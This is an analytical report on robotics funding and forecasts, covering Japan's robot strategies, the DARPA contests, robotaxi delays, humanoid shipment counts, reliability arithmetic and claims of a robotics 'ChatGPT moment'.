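The 20-fold target became part of Japan's New Robot Strategy of 2015. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe also wanted to double the market for industrial robots to 1.2 trillion yen by 2020, according to The Nation's *Japan plans robot revolution*. The government aimed for 100 billion yen of robot projects over five years, including private money.

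In 2020 robot makers in Japan received orders worth 858.8 billion yen, according to the Japan Robot Association's *2020年度事業報告書* (2021). If this figure covers the same things as the target for industrial robots, the industry reached 72% of the target and achieved less than half of the planned growth. The pandemic doesn't explain the shortfall, because orders rose by 5.8% that year and had been only about 812 billion yen in 2019.

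Service robots probably fell further short. In *Recent Status on Robot Industry in Japan*, written as the deadline year began, Mori (2020) found many new robots and trials but concluded that the promised revolution had hardly happened.

The EU-Japan Centre's *Robotics* (2024) gives a more favourable account, crediting the strategy with Japan's lead in robotics, but Japan led long before the strategy and its lead had shrunk by 2020. Komatsu put Japan's share of industrial robots at about 60% in 2003, while *Robotics* says the country made 47% of the world's robots by 2020.

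Europe's SPARC partnership began in 2014. The European Commission planned to contribute about €700 million, and some 180 companies and research organisations about €2.1 billion, according to Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. The Commission hoped for 240,000 new jobs and 42% of the world robotics market. Both could be achieved without robots gaining any particular ability. The market share is also hard to judge, because Kuka, one of Europe's largest robot makers, kept building robots in Germany after China's Midea bought it in 2016.

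The US National Robotics Initiative, announced in 2011 with up to $70 million, paid for research on robots that work beside people. It set no target date for developing these robots, so we can't tell from its record whether officials expected progress too soon.

### What came out of the DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the American defence research agency, set a much clearer test. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, it announced a contest for robots that could work in a damaged industrial plant. In the June 2015 final, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, which included driving a small vehicle, getting out, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs.

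KAIST, a South Korean university, won the $2 million first prize by finishing all eight tasks in under 45 minutes. Only two of the other 22 teams completed the course. Operators guided the robots over a deliberately unreliable connection, and many robots fell over. AIST had named climbing into a vehicle as a next step 12 years earlier, but some teams skipped the task of getting out of one.

The contest had more influence through the people and methods it produced. Google bought seven robotics start-ups in late 2013, and the Cabinet Secretariat notes that they included one of the contest's leading teams. That team was Schaft, whose robot was developed from Japan's HRP-2. Google shut Schaft down in 2018. Google also bought and later sold Boston Dynamics, which had built the Atlas humanoid that several teams used. Jerry Pratt, who helped lead the second-placed team, became chief technology officer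 of the humanoid company Figure, and Apptronik's founders had worked on NASA's entry. Many teams solved an optimisation problem many times a second to calculate how the robot could move its whole body without losing balance, and humanoid developers continued to use this approach.

DARPA's money helped produce the humanoids now being tested in factories, but this took about a decade, and much of the benefit went to companies that hadn't competed.

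### Kiva, Rethink and Pepper

Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems in March 2012. A Kiva robot drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who picks out the item. It follows markers on the floor and doesn't need hands or any understanding of what it is carrying. Kiva already had paying customers, so Amazon was buying a product that worked. By mid-2025 Amazon had more than a million robots of various kinds in its warehouses. It had also stopped selling Kiva's robots to other companies, which left room for rivals such as Geekplus.

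Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, started Rethink Robotics in 2008 to make more general factory robots, and the company raised about $150 million. Its two-armed robot Baxter went on sale in 2012 for $22,000, and a worker could teach it a job by moving its arms. Baxter was cheap and safe but too imprecise for many factory jobs, and Rethink closed in 2018. Meanwhile, Denmark's Universal Robots sold simpler, more precise arms to the same kind of customer, and the American company Teradyne bought it for $285 million in 2015. Rethink's investors were right that factories would buy robots that work beside people, even though the company they backed failed.

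Pepper, a humanoid on wheels that SoftBank introduced in 2014, was supposed to recognise and respond to people's emotions. The first 1,000 sold out in a minute in June 2015. SoftBank made about 27,000 and stopped production in 2020, by which time Pepper was best known for greeting visitors in shops and offices. The early sales showed how curious people were about the robot, and the record shipments that humanoid makers have reported to laboratories, showrooms and training grounds may also reflect curiosity.

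### Self-driving cars from the desert to the city

DARPA also started the modern race to build self-driving cars. In its first contest, in March 2004, no vehicle got further than about 7 miles along a desert route of more than 140. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University won. In November 2007 six finished a 60-mile course on a closed military base, where they had to obey traffic rules around other cars.

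This was remarkable progress in under four years, and teams demonstrated it in strict public tests rather than in videos. Yet the first driverless taxi service open to the public came 13 years after the 2007 contest. The contest course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and a team had to finish it only once. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have 3.77 crashes with injuries per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). To match them, a driverless car has to average more than 4,000 times the length of the 2007 course between such crashes.

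Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and started its own project in 2009, which later became Waymo. From about 2015 carmakers joined in and made public promises. The delays can be measured against what companies later delivered:

| Who and when | Promise | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin, 2012 | Ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | 3 years |
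| Tesla's Elon Musk, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car | More than 7 years |
| Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of driverless cars in ride services in 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 | Never delivered |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in part of San Francisco in June 2022 | About 3 years, then withdrawn |
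| Waymo, March 2018 | Enough cars for a million trips a day by about 2022 | About 500,000 trips a week in March 2026 | More than 4 years so far |

How late robotaxis were depends on what counts as arrival. A small public service began about three years later than Brin had forecast, but roughly when later forecasts had predicted. A mass service is much further behind. Waymo's 500,000 rides a week are about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the million daily rides it had planned for. If rides doubled every year from March 2026, Waymo would reach a million a day around the start of 2030, seven or eight years late.

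Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's driverless car project, was less optimistic. He said in 2016 that driverless cars might take three years or 30, depending on the place. So far he has been more accurate than the carmakers, perhaps because he had seen more of what goes wrong on real roads.

### Who got the money, and who gives the rides

Ford promised the self-driving car company Argo AI $1 billion in 2017, and Volkswagen later committed $2.6 billion in cash and assets. When they stopped funding it in October 2022, Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, its self-driving taxi company. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors gave up on the taxi service in December 2024. These investors had access to the engineers and the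 cars, but the diligence that should make a large investment good evidence of progress did not prevent their losses.

Waymo is the exception, since its service grew tenfold in 22 months after years of delay. Human Progress' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Paid Robotaxi Trips Since May* reports that weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 100,000 that August. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026.

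Growth has since slowed. TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* reported that in late October Waymo was still giving a figure of "more than 500,000" rides a week, now in 15 metropolitan areas, and aiming for a million by the end of the year. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) gave the same figure in early December. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses more exact numbers from California's regulator. Waymo gave a record of about 357,000 rides a week there in September, only 8% above its April peak.

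Funding was a poor guide to when self-driving ridership would grow. Investment in self-driving companies collapsed in 2025, by F-Prime's count, yet Waymo more than tripled its rides that year, to 15 million. Those rides relied on work that investors had funded years earlier.

Driverless cars have arrived, but they still mishandle unusual situations. El Español reports that, by Waymo's own figures, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November after three drove into an active construction zone and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, for the second time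 in 2026.

Profit is further off for Waymo. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's results separately, but Waymo still depends on outside money, including a $16 billion round in February and a $5 billion loan in October. In California, its cars drove 47.9% of their third-quarter miles without a passenger. Investors who bought in 2024, when Waymo was worth about $45 billion, have nearly tripled their money on paper, though their gain depends on what the next buyer will pay.

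### Arrival, timing and profit

| Case | Did the technology arrive? | On time? | Did the funded companies profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's humanoids, 1998–2002 | As research machines, but not for rescue work | No | Hardly any humanoid business by 2002 |
| Japan's strategy for 2020 | More robots, but no revolution | No | Unclear |
| DARPA Robotics Challenge | Partly, after about a decade | No date set | Schaft closed, others found buyers |
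| Kiva | Yes | It already worked | Yes, through the sale to Amazon |
| Rethink | Yes, mainly from a competitor | Roughly | No |
| Pepper | Only as a greeter | No | No |
| Self-driving taxis | Yes, in some cities | Mostly years late | Argo and Cruise no, Waymo probably not yet |

Rethink and self-driving cars show why company outcomes should be judged separately from technical progress. Someone who judged robots that work beside people by Rethink's bankruptcy, or driverless taxis by the closure of Argo and Cruise, would have wrongly concluded that the technology had failed. Companies can also fail after their technology succeeds, as iRobot did.

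In these cases, funding predicted progress best when it went to a machine that already did a narrow job for paying customers, as Kiva's did. Funding for general ability came with target dates that were almost always too early. Japan's humanoid project and the carmakers' promises of 2015 to 2018 had both fallen short after five years, the period that counts as "near" in the worked example. Two booms are too few to give a probability, but they are a reason to treat funding as likely in the "far" worlds, since investors and governments have paid for robots that were far off.

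### Does the delay carry over to robots?

Self-driving cars may be too pessimistic a precedent, because a car's mistakes can kill. A home robot that drops a towel can pick it up and try again. Developers could therefore sell a useful home robot that is far less reliable than a self-driving taxi must be, and they wouldn't need a city's permission to operate it. The advantage is smaller for heavy humanoids, which can fall on a child, and for jobs that involve a stove or a frail person.

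However, self-driving cars are too optimistic a precedent for home robots, which have to deal with more variety. A car has to steer, accelerate and brake without touching anything, on roads that have markings, rules and detailed maps. A home robot has to handle objects that bend, spill and break, in rooms that differ from house to house. If it does 50 small tasks a day and succeeds at 99% of them, it fails once every two days on average. At 90%, it fails five times a day, which is too often to save the owner much work.

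People can cover some of those failures. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides. A robot service could also start with people on call, if the robots needed help rarely enough for one person to look after many of them. Such a service would be weaker evidence of autonomy than it looked, unless the company published how often people stepped in.

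A more fundamental objection is that most of these cases came before learned robot control. Japan's humanoid relied on a remote operator, the robots in DARPA's contest combined human guidance with movements planned from mathematical models, and Baxter largely repeated what a worker had shown it. Computers were also far weaker. Komatsu quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that $1,000 of computing power matched a lizard's vision, about 100,000 times less than a human's. Vision-language-action models date only from 2023, so the failures of 2002 or 2015 provide little evidence about what these models can achieve.

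This is a good reason to discount the older humanoid projects, but a weaker one for discounting the driverless car forecasts of 2015 to 2018. Those forecasts also followed a breakthrough in machine learning, when neural networks became much better at recognising images after 2012. Learned vision made driverless cars possible, but it took a long time to handle rare situations that the training data hardly covered, and construction zones still cause trouble in 2026. Learned robot control could have the same problem, with many more kinds of rare situation.

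Google's self-driving car project took 11 years to reach a public driverless service and 15 to reach 50,000 paid rides a week. If general-purpose robots took as long, counting from the first vision-language-action model in 2023, they would reach a small public service in 2034 and a substantial one in 2038. The starting year is debatable, and a single precedent can't support a precise date. Robots could arrive sooner if customers tolerate mistakes and the new models adapt quickly to unfamiliar homes, or later if each new task needs years of work.

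## How much useful work are today's robots doing?

Waymo reports how many rides its cars give and how many miles they drive empty, so outsiders can track how much useful work the cars do. Humanoid makers mostly report how many robots they ship. Shipments are growing fast, but the counts differ by a factor of two or more, and most of the robots give performances, greet visitors or record training data.

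### Counting humanoids

Estimates of humanoid robot numbers for 2025 range from about 7,000 to about 18,000. The International Federation of Robotics gives the lowest figure, in a press release that LiveNews.co.nz published as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres and excludes those sold to consumers and armed forces. The research firm IDC gives the highest figure and includes smaller robots. Only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 AgiBot robots it counts were full-size, according to CGTN, so height could explain most of the difference between the two estimates. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure between them.

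Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 above 22,000, not far from Smart Analytics Global's 19,100. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) attributes the World Robot Conference report, which gives a much higher figure for China alone, to an industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100.

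| Who counts | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics, full-size only | About 7,000 | |
| Omdia | About 13,000 | |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | About 18,000 | |
| Smart Analytics Global | | 19,100 |
| Committee of 100, Chinese makers only | | More than 40,000 |

The Committee may have counted robots made rather than robots delivered, since the industry ministry's similar figure for the end of June was for production. Unitree made more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and delivered more than 5,500, according to 24 Chasa, while Omdia credits it with only 4,200. But if every maker had produced 18% more than it delivered, as Unitree did, Smart Analytics Global's figure of 19,100 would rise only to about 22,600.

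Orders counted as shipments could explain more of the gap between the Committee's figure and Smart Analytics Global's. *上半年中国人形机器人出货量已超过4万台，广东贡献量如何？* (杭, 2026) reports that UBTech had taken 13,361 orders for its U1 humanoid by 30 June, while Counterpoint puts the company's shipments of all humanoids at only about 1,000 for the half-year. If the Committee counted these orders, they would account for more than half of the gap.

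Small robots may add a few thousand. Bumi, a 98-centimetre humanoid that chats with children and teaches them to program and dance, has sold thousands of units since April, according to Xinhua. The Committee may also have found more small companies, since Counterpoint's total leaves only about 3,000 robots for all makers outside the top five.

Wheeled robots are a less likely explanation, because Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global already include them. Counting them as humanoids does affect which company leads the market. According to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), Unitree objects to AgiBot counting wheeled robots as humanoids, and says it has built 18,000 two-legged robots in total.

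The Committee and Smart Analytics Global do agree that China has 97% of the world market. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's figure. On the Committee's count, the remaining 3% would be about 1,200 foreign robots, twice as many as on Smart Analytics Global's. The Committee may have used a broader definition that doubled both the Chinese and the foreign totals, or it may have taken the 97% from another source.

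About 20,000 is the better estimate of how many robots reached customers in the first half of 2026, because the two research firms break their totals down by maker and rank the same five companies in the same order. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both rely on what the makers tell them, but Counterpoint has since counted more than 38,000 robots for the first nine months of the year, which is still fewer than the Committee gives for the first six (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026).

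### Next to ordinary robots

Factories installed more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025, including 354,000 in China, and now have 5 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed at least 33 industrial robots for every humanoid shipped, even on IDC's count. Industrial installations rose by about 60,000 that year, more than three times the number of humanoids shipped.

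Humanoids are also a small part of the market for service robots, which work outside factory production. Companies bought 117,500 robots for transport and logistics in 2025. Hospitals and clinics bought 8,400 surgical robots, more than the 7,000 full-size humanoids in the federation's count.

These comparisons probably make humanoids look more useful than they are, because factories normally install industrial robots, such as welding arms, for production. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought them, or companies were using them to generate data for AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. In its press release, the federation describes the same 7,000 robots as intended for uses beyond research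 and entertainment. Both can be true if the federation classes robots by intended use and Bieller was describing how buyers actually used them.

The federation doesn't expect mass adoption of general-purpose humanoids in factories or homes in the near or medium term. It represents an industry that sells mostly conventional robots, so it has some reason to be sceptical, but the first-half figures on who uses humanoids support this view.

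### Who uses them

Counterpoint sorts shipments by use. The exact shares below come from the Spanish-language report on its data, and the numbers of robots are approximate, based on a total of 22,000:

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
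| Factories | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |
| Everything else | 2.7% | 600 |

So fewer than 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months, and some of those were for trials. Bieller says carmakers, among the earliest adopters, have "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids in their plants.

Smart Analytics Global's figure of more than 70% for industrial and commercial uses may be consistent with Counterpoint's breakdown. Counterpoint's shares for entertainment, guidance, factories and warehouses add up to 70.3%, so the two firms may just be categorising the same uses differently.

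The mix of uses has changed since 2025, when more than 85% of humanoids went to shows, education, data collection and guided tours, by IDC's count. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences argues in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* that growth now comes from real commercial use and no longer depends on demonstration orders and policy-backed pilots. Counterpoint's third-quarter figures support his claim for parks, shops and reception desks, which supplied most of the growth. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. But Counterpoint still describes factory and warehouse deployments as proof of concept and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

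A theme park can have a good commercial reason to buy robots, because it earns money if visitors enjoy them. But visitors may enjoy a robot partly because it is new, and a preprogrammed routine is enough to entertain them, so even a thousand robots in parks would be weak evidence that a robot could learn an unfamiliar job.

These figures have no separate category for state bodies. Robots at state-backed training grounds probably count as data production, and those State Grid has ordered would probably count as industrial use. Schools and universities are also hard to separate from companies that buy robots for research.

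The home market is too small for Counterpoint to list as one of its main categories. Noetix is right to say that humanoids have begun to enter households, since it has sold thousands of its Bumi robots. But Bumi is a toy and teaching aid, so these sales don't show that families will pay for a robot that does housework.

### Orders and deliveries

The London company Humanoid claims 34,000 pre-orders, according to *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is more than all the humanoids Counterpoint counted worldwide in the first half of 2026. But when Humanoid announced the figure in July, it hadn't delivered any commercial robots. It planned to have a test version ready in the last quarter of the year and begin commercial production after that.

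Humanoid values its pre-orders at $2.4 billion, according to Eastern Eye, or about $70,000 a robot. These pre-orders are stronger evidence of demand if customers have paid large non-refundable deposits than if they have signed letters of interest, which let them withdraw if the robot disappoints. Even firm orders show only that customers expect the robot to be useful, since none of them has yet put one to work.

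Large orders can take a long time to deliver. UBTech shipped about 3,200 robots in the third quarter, 19.8% of Counterpoint's total. With about 1,000 in the first half, it shipped roughly 4,200 humanoids of all models in nine months, less than a third of the U1 orders it had announced by June.

Leju, another Chinese maker, shipped 650 humanoids in the first half of the year, and in August it signed an international order for more than 10,000. A new production line it runs with a partner can finish one every 30 minutes. Even running nonstop, the line would take about seven months to build 10,000.

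Company forecasts need the same caution. AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). By Counterpoint's figures, it had shipped about 14,300 humanoids by the end of September. Unless the forecast includes many robots of other kinds, AgiBot would have to ship at least 25,000 more in three months to meet it, well over the number it shipped in the previous nine.

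### Robots with a job

The Committee claims in its report that humanoids have moved beyond small trials into routine use. On the same occasion, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) described manufacturers as putting robots on "trial factory lines". Performance data would help settle which description is more accurate, but companies publish little of it and usually measure it themselves.

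One of the best results comes from a Zhengzhou plant owned by the Chinese battery maker CATL. Robots from the start-up Spirit AI connect flexible cables there with a success rate above 99% in tests, according to Portfolio.hu, which draws on Reuters. This is harder than moving a rigid part along a fixed path because cables bend differently each time. The task is also close to the connector job in the Chinese industry ministry's example form. But the success rate doesn't show how fast the robots work, how long they run or how often someone has to help.

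AgiBot reports a 100% success rate for robots that separate good products from defective ones in a factory. A perfect score means little without the number of attempts. A robot that makes no mistakes in 100 independent attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts without a mistake.

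AgiBot's installation times are more informative. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later ones took one to two weeks each. This suggests that the company can copy a working solution quickly, which matters for sales. But the shorter times are for repeating the same job, and a robot with general ability should also need little time to set up for a new one.

The American company Figure has given more detail than most companies about how many hours its robots work. It reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina over 11 months. That is about 72 parts an hour and 26 hours of work a week. Figure also said the robots had contributed to 30,000 cars, or about three parts per car. Its targets were to place more than 99% of parts accurately and to need no human intervention during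 a shift, but the totals don't show how often the robots met them.

The logistics company GXO has paid to use Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit at a warehouse in Georgia since June 2024. Agility says Digit had moved 100,000 plastic bins there by November 2025, an average of fewer than 300 each working day. A contract this long is better evidence of useful work than a short trial, though the volume is small for a warehouse.

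Other deployments have a clear task but no published rate. Robots from Robbyant, part of the Chinese technology group Ant, put together orders in two Shanghai pharmacies while staff supervise. Galbot's pharmacy robots have moved from a pilot into daily operation with the delivery company Meituan, and ROBOTERA's humanoids pick up and turn parcels at more than ten logistics centres.

### The people behind the robot

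The hardest thing for outsiders to judge is how much human help robots get. The International Federation of Robotics counts a robot as a humanoid only if it operates autonomously, yet it says that current applications often need teleoperation. At Beijing's humanoid half marathon in April 2026, only 38% of the teams used fully autonomous navigation, even though the scoring favoured it.

Home robots may need even more help. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 NEO humanoid in October 2025, it said that an employee could steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. If employees did most of the cleaning this way, NEO's sales would be weak evidence of robot intelligence.

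Robots built for narrow tasks can be easier to assess. The Chinese company Robot++ makes machines that climb steel walls and inspect industrial tanks. One of its engineers told Global Times that workers need scaffolding and 15 days to a month to inspect a large spherical tank, while the robots grind and inspect it in four days without scaffolding. The claim comes from the seller, but a tank owner could check it by timing one inspection. Few humanoid makers give such a direct comparison.

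### Why 99% may not be enough

A success rate of 99% sounds close to perfect, but it matters whether it applies to a whole job or to each action within it. If every step of a job has to go right and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing the job is

P = p^n

where p is the chance that one step succeeds and n is the number of steps. For a job of 100 steps at 99% each, P is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

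| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

To finish a 100-step job 99% of the time, a robot needs to succeed at 99.99% of the steps, which means failing a hundred times less often than a robot that succeeds at 99% of them. Plugging in one cable may take only a few steps, while clearing a table, loading the dishwasher and wiping up can easily take a hundred.

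The calculation understates the robot's chance of success if it can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose it gets a second attempt at each step, also with a 99% chance of success. It then fails a step only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 steps, so its chance of finishing the 100-step job rises from 37% to 99%. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter more than a small improvement in the first attempt. A second attempt doesn't help if the first breaks a glass or damages a battery, and the robot may fail again for the same reason.

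In a factory, a person can also fix the robot's failures. If a robot just meets the ministry's standard for plugging in connectors and each failure takes a worker five minutes to fix, one person can look after about five robots. If the robot fails on 5% of attempts, it needs an hour of help for every hour it works, so the factory might as well have the worker do the job.

### Which measures would show usefulness

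The International Federation of Robotics says that humanoids must match conventional automation on cycle times, energy use and maintenance costs, in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*. Cost per completed task combines these with the human help a robot needs:

Cost per task = (hourly cost of the robot + hourly cost of human help) / tasks completed per hour

Suppose a worker costs 40 yuan an hour and completes 100 tasks in that time. A humanoid costs 300,000 yuan, lasts five years, needs 5 yuan an hour for power and repairs, and works at half the worker's speed. It works 4,000 hours a year on two shifts a day, or 2,000 on one. These figures are illustrative, though the price is at the low end of MERICS's range for an average Chinese humanoid.

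| Who does the work | Robot cost per hour | Human cost per hour | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | | 40 yuan | 0.40 yuan |
| Robot, two shifts, no help | 20 yuan | 0 | 0.40 yuan |
| Robot, two shifts, helped a fifth of the time | 20 yuan | 8 yuan | 0.56 yuan |
| Robot, one shift, helped a fifth of the time | 35 yuan | 8 yuan | 0.86 yuan |
| Robot, two shifts, teleoperated throughout | 20 yuan | 40 yuan | 1.20 yuan |

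All four robots in the table complete 50 tasks an hour, so videos of them would look the same. Their costs differ by a factor of three because of how many hours they work and how much help they get. A company that published only a success rate would leave out both the hours and the help.

The number of hours a robot works without human help is worth publishing as a separate figure, as long as the company also says what the robot was doing. A robot can patrol an empty corridor for weeks without a problem, but working that long without help in a busy pharmacy, with new products arriving and customers waiting, would be far more impressive.

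When a factory keeps its costs secret, outsiders can still look for repeat orders as a sign that its robots are useful. Counterpoint says that Booster Robotics, which entered the top five in the third quarter, sells to developers, educators and robot competitions, and gets repeat orders from institutions. These customers evidently find the robots useful for research, teaching and sport. If a carmaker went from ten humanoids to several hundred, at full price and with no government target to meet, that would be much stronger evidence that humanoids can do a worker's job.

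## What would a "ChatGPT moment" for robotics be, and has it come?

Repeat orders from carmakers would build up over years, but many people in robotics expect capable robots to spread quickly after a "ChatGPT moment". Some say that moment has already come. Whether they are right depends on which part of ChatGPT's success they mean.

### Three jumps in one phrase

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the technology behind it was older. The transformer, the network design it uses, dates from 2017, and GPT-3, an earlier model in the same family, from 2020. Fortune (2026) attributes ChatGPT's success to the user experience. Anyone could open a web page and type a question. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months, according to a report by the bank UBS cited in The Irish Times' *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* (2026). Serving each new user took a little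 computing power, but OpenAI didn't have to build or deliver a machine, because people already owned phones and computers.

A similar moment in robotics could mean a jump in general ability, in public use or in investment. With language models, ability grew over several years, mass use followed within weeks, and the largest investments came later. In robotics the investment has come first:

| Jump | Language models | Robots, by early December 2026 |
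|---|---|---|
| General ability | Grew for several years before ChatGPT | Promising trials, but no robot has publicly passed a broad test |
| Public use | 100 million monthly users in two months | About 20,000 humanoids shipped in half a year, mostly for shows, research and guiding visitors |
| Investment | Largest rounds came after mass use | Record funding before mass use |

Unitree's listing shows that investment can jump without a similar advance in the robots. Its shares closed 460% above their offer price on 19 August 2026. The next day its founder, Wang Xingxing, said that the ChatGPT moment was at least two years away and that Unitree's robots were less efficient than people and needed retraining for every new task (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*). Spending on computing can also rise before many robots are in use.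 Figure's deal with the cloud company Nscale starts at about $3.5 billion and could exceed $6 billion, according to Wallstreetcn, although few Figure robots are at work yet. A funding boom can't prove that the moment has come, because investors who expect a breakthrough have to pay before it happens, whether or not they are right.

Some people, including an executive in China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), use the phrase to mean only that a new technology has moved from niche circles into public consciousness. By that definition, the moment had arguably come in China by early 2025, when Unitree's humanoids performed a folk dance on television for an audience that ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution* puts at more than a billion people. But a robot doesn't need general ability to perform a dance.

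### From "around the corner" to "here"

Jensen Huang has used the phrase most prominently, speaking as chief executive of Nvidia at CES, the yearly electronics fair in Las Vegas:

| Date | Where | What he said about the ChatGPT moment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2025 | CES keynote | For general robotics, it is "just around the corner" |
| 5 January 2026 | Nvidia press release | For robotics, it "is here" |
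| 5 January 2026 | Statement to the press | For physical AI, it "is here" |
| 5 January 2026 | CES keynote | For physical AI, it is "nearly here" |

On the same day in 2026, Huang claimed in a press release that the moment had come and said on stage that it almost had. The release, Nvidia (2026), lists the claim among its "forward-looking statements", which may turn out to be wrong. Lawyers add such lists routinely, so this doesn't show that Nvidia doubted the claim, but it is odd to call a statement about something that has already happened "forward-looking".

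Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes Huang's definition, the point "when machines begin to understand, reason and act in the real world". He added that robotaxis were among the first to benefit. The claim about robotaxis is easier to defend than one about general-purpose robots, since Waymo already gives hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week. Huang's definition is also much easier to meet than one that requires general-purpose robots, because a machine can begin to reason about the world long before it can do most household chores.

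Nvidia gains if others believe Huang's claim. The press release containing it also advertises a robot computer for $1,999. Fortune (2025) described the expected robotics moment as part of Nvidia's plan to create the next wave of demand for its chips. Robots, cars and drones bring Nvidia about $10 billion a year, some 3% of its revenue, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh. In an interview published by the Chinese news site Ifeng in August 2026, Huang predicted that robots would become Nvidia's next $100 billion market. He sees the work of far more robot developers than most people do, but he has reason to announce the moment early, so his announcement is weak evidence that it has come.

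### Wang Xingxing's changing test

Wang has proposed more specific tests than Huang, and has changed both the test and the date several times:

| When he spoke | What would count | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | A general-purpose robot model | By the end of 2025 |
| August 2025 | Handing a bottle of water to one person in a crowd, in an unfamiliar place | In one to five years |
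| April 2026 | 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places, by voice command | In two to three years |
| August 2026 | About 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar place, by voice or text | In two to ten years |
| October 2026 | 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places, by voice or text | In one or two years |

The first forecast comes from ChinaTalk, the second from Yicai Global's *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (2025) and the third from CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026). The deadline for the first has passed, and Wang himself said in August 2026 that robots still couldn't adapt easily to new tasks. The test has also become harder, since a robot could learn to hand over a bottle without learning to cook or clean.

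The 80% standard is clearer than Huang's definition but still leaves room for argument. A robot that did 80% of tasks in 80% of places and nothing anywhere else would do only 64% of tasks across all places. Which tasks it fails also matters. A robot that dependably did every chore except ironing and cooking would be a useful product, but one that failed at a random fifth of its attempts would save its owner little work.

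Wang shortened his forecast in the autumn because of GPT-6 Astra, the general model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026. That month he said that Unitree had tested GPT-6 on its robots with encouraging results, according to Portfolio.hu. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* reports that he told an industrial fair in Shanghai on 12 October that a GPT-7 released in 2027 might "directly crack the problems of embodied intelligence". If it did, robot makers could get much of the missing ability from a model that another company built for other purposes.

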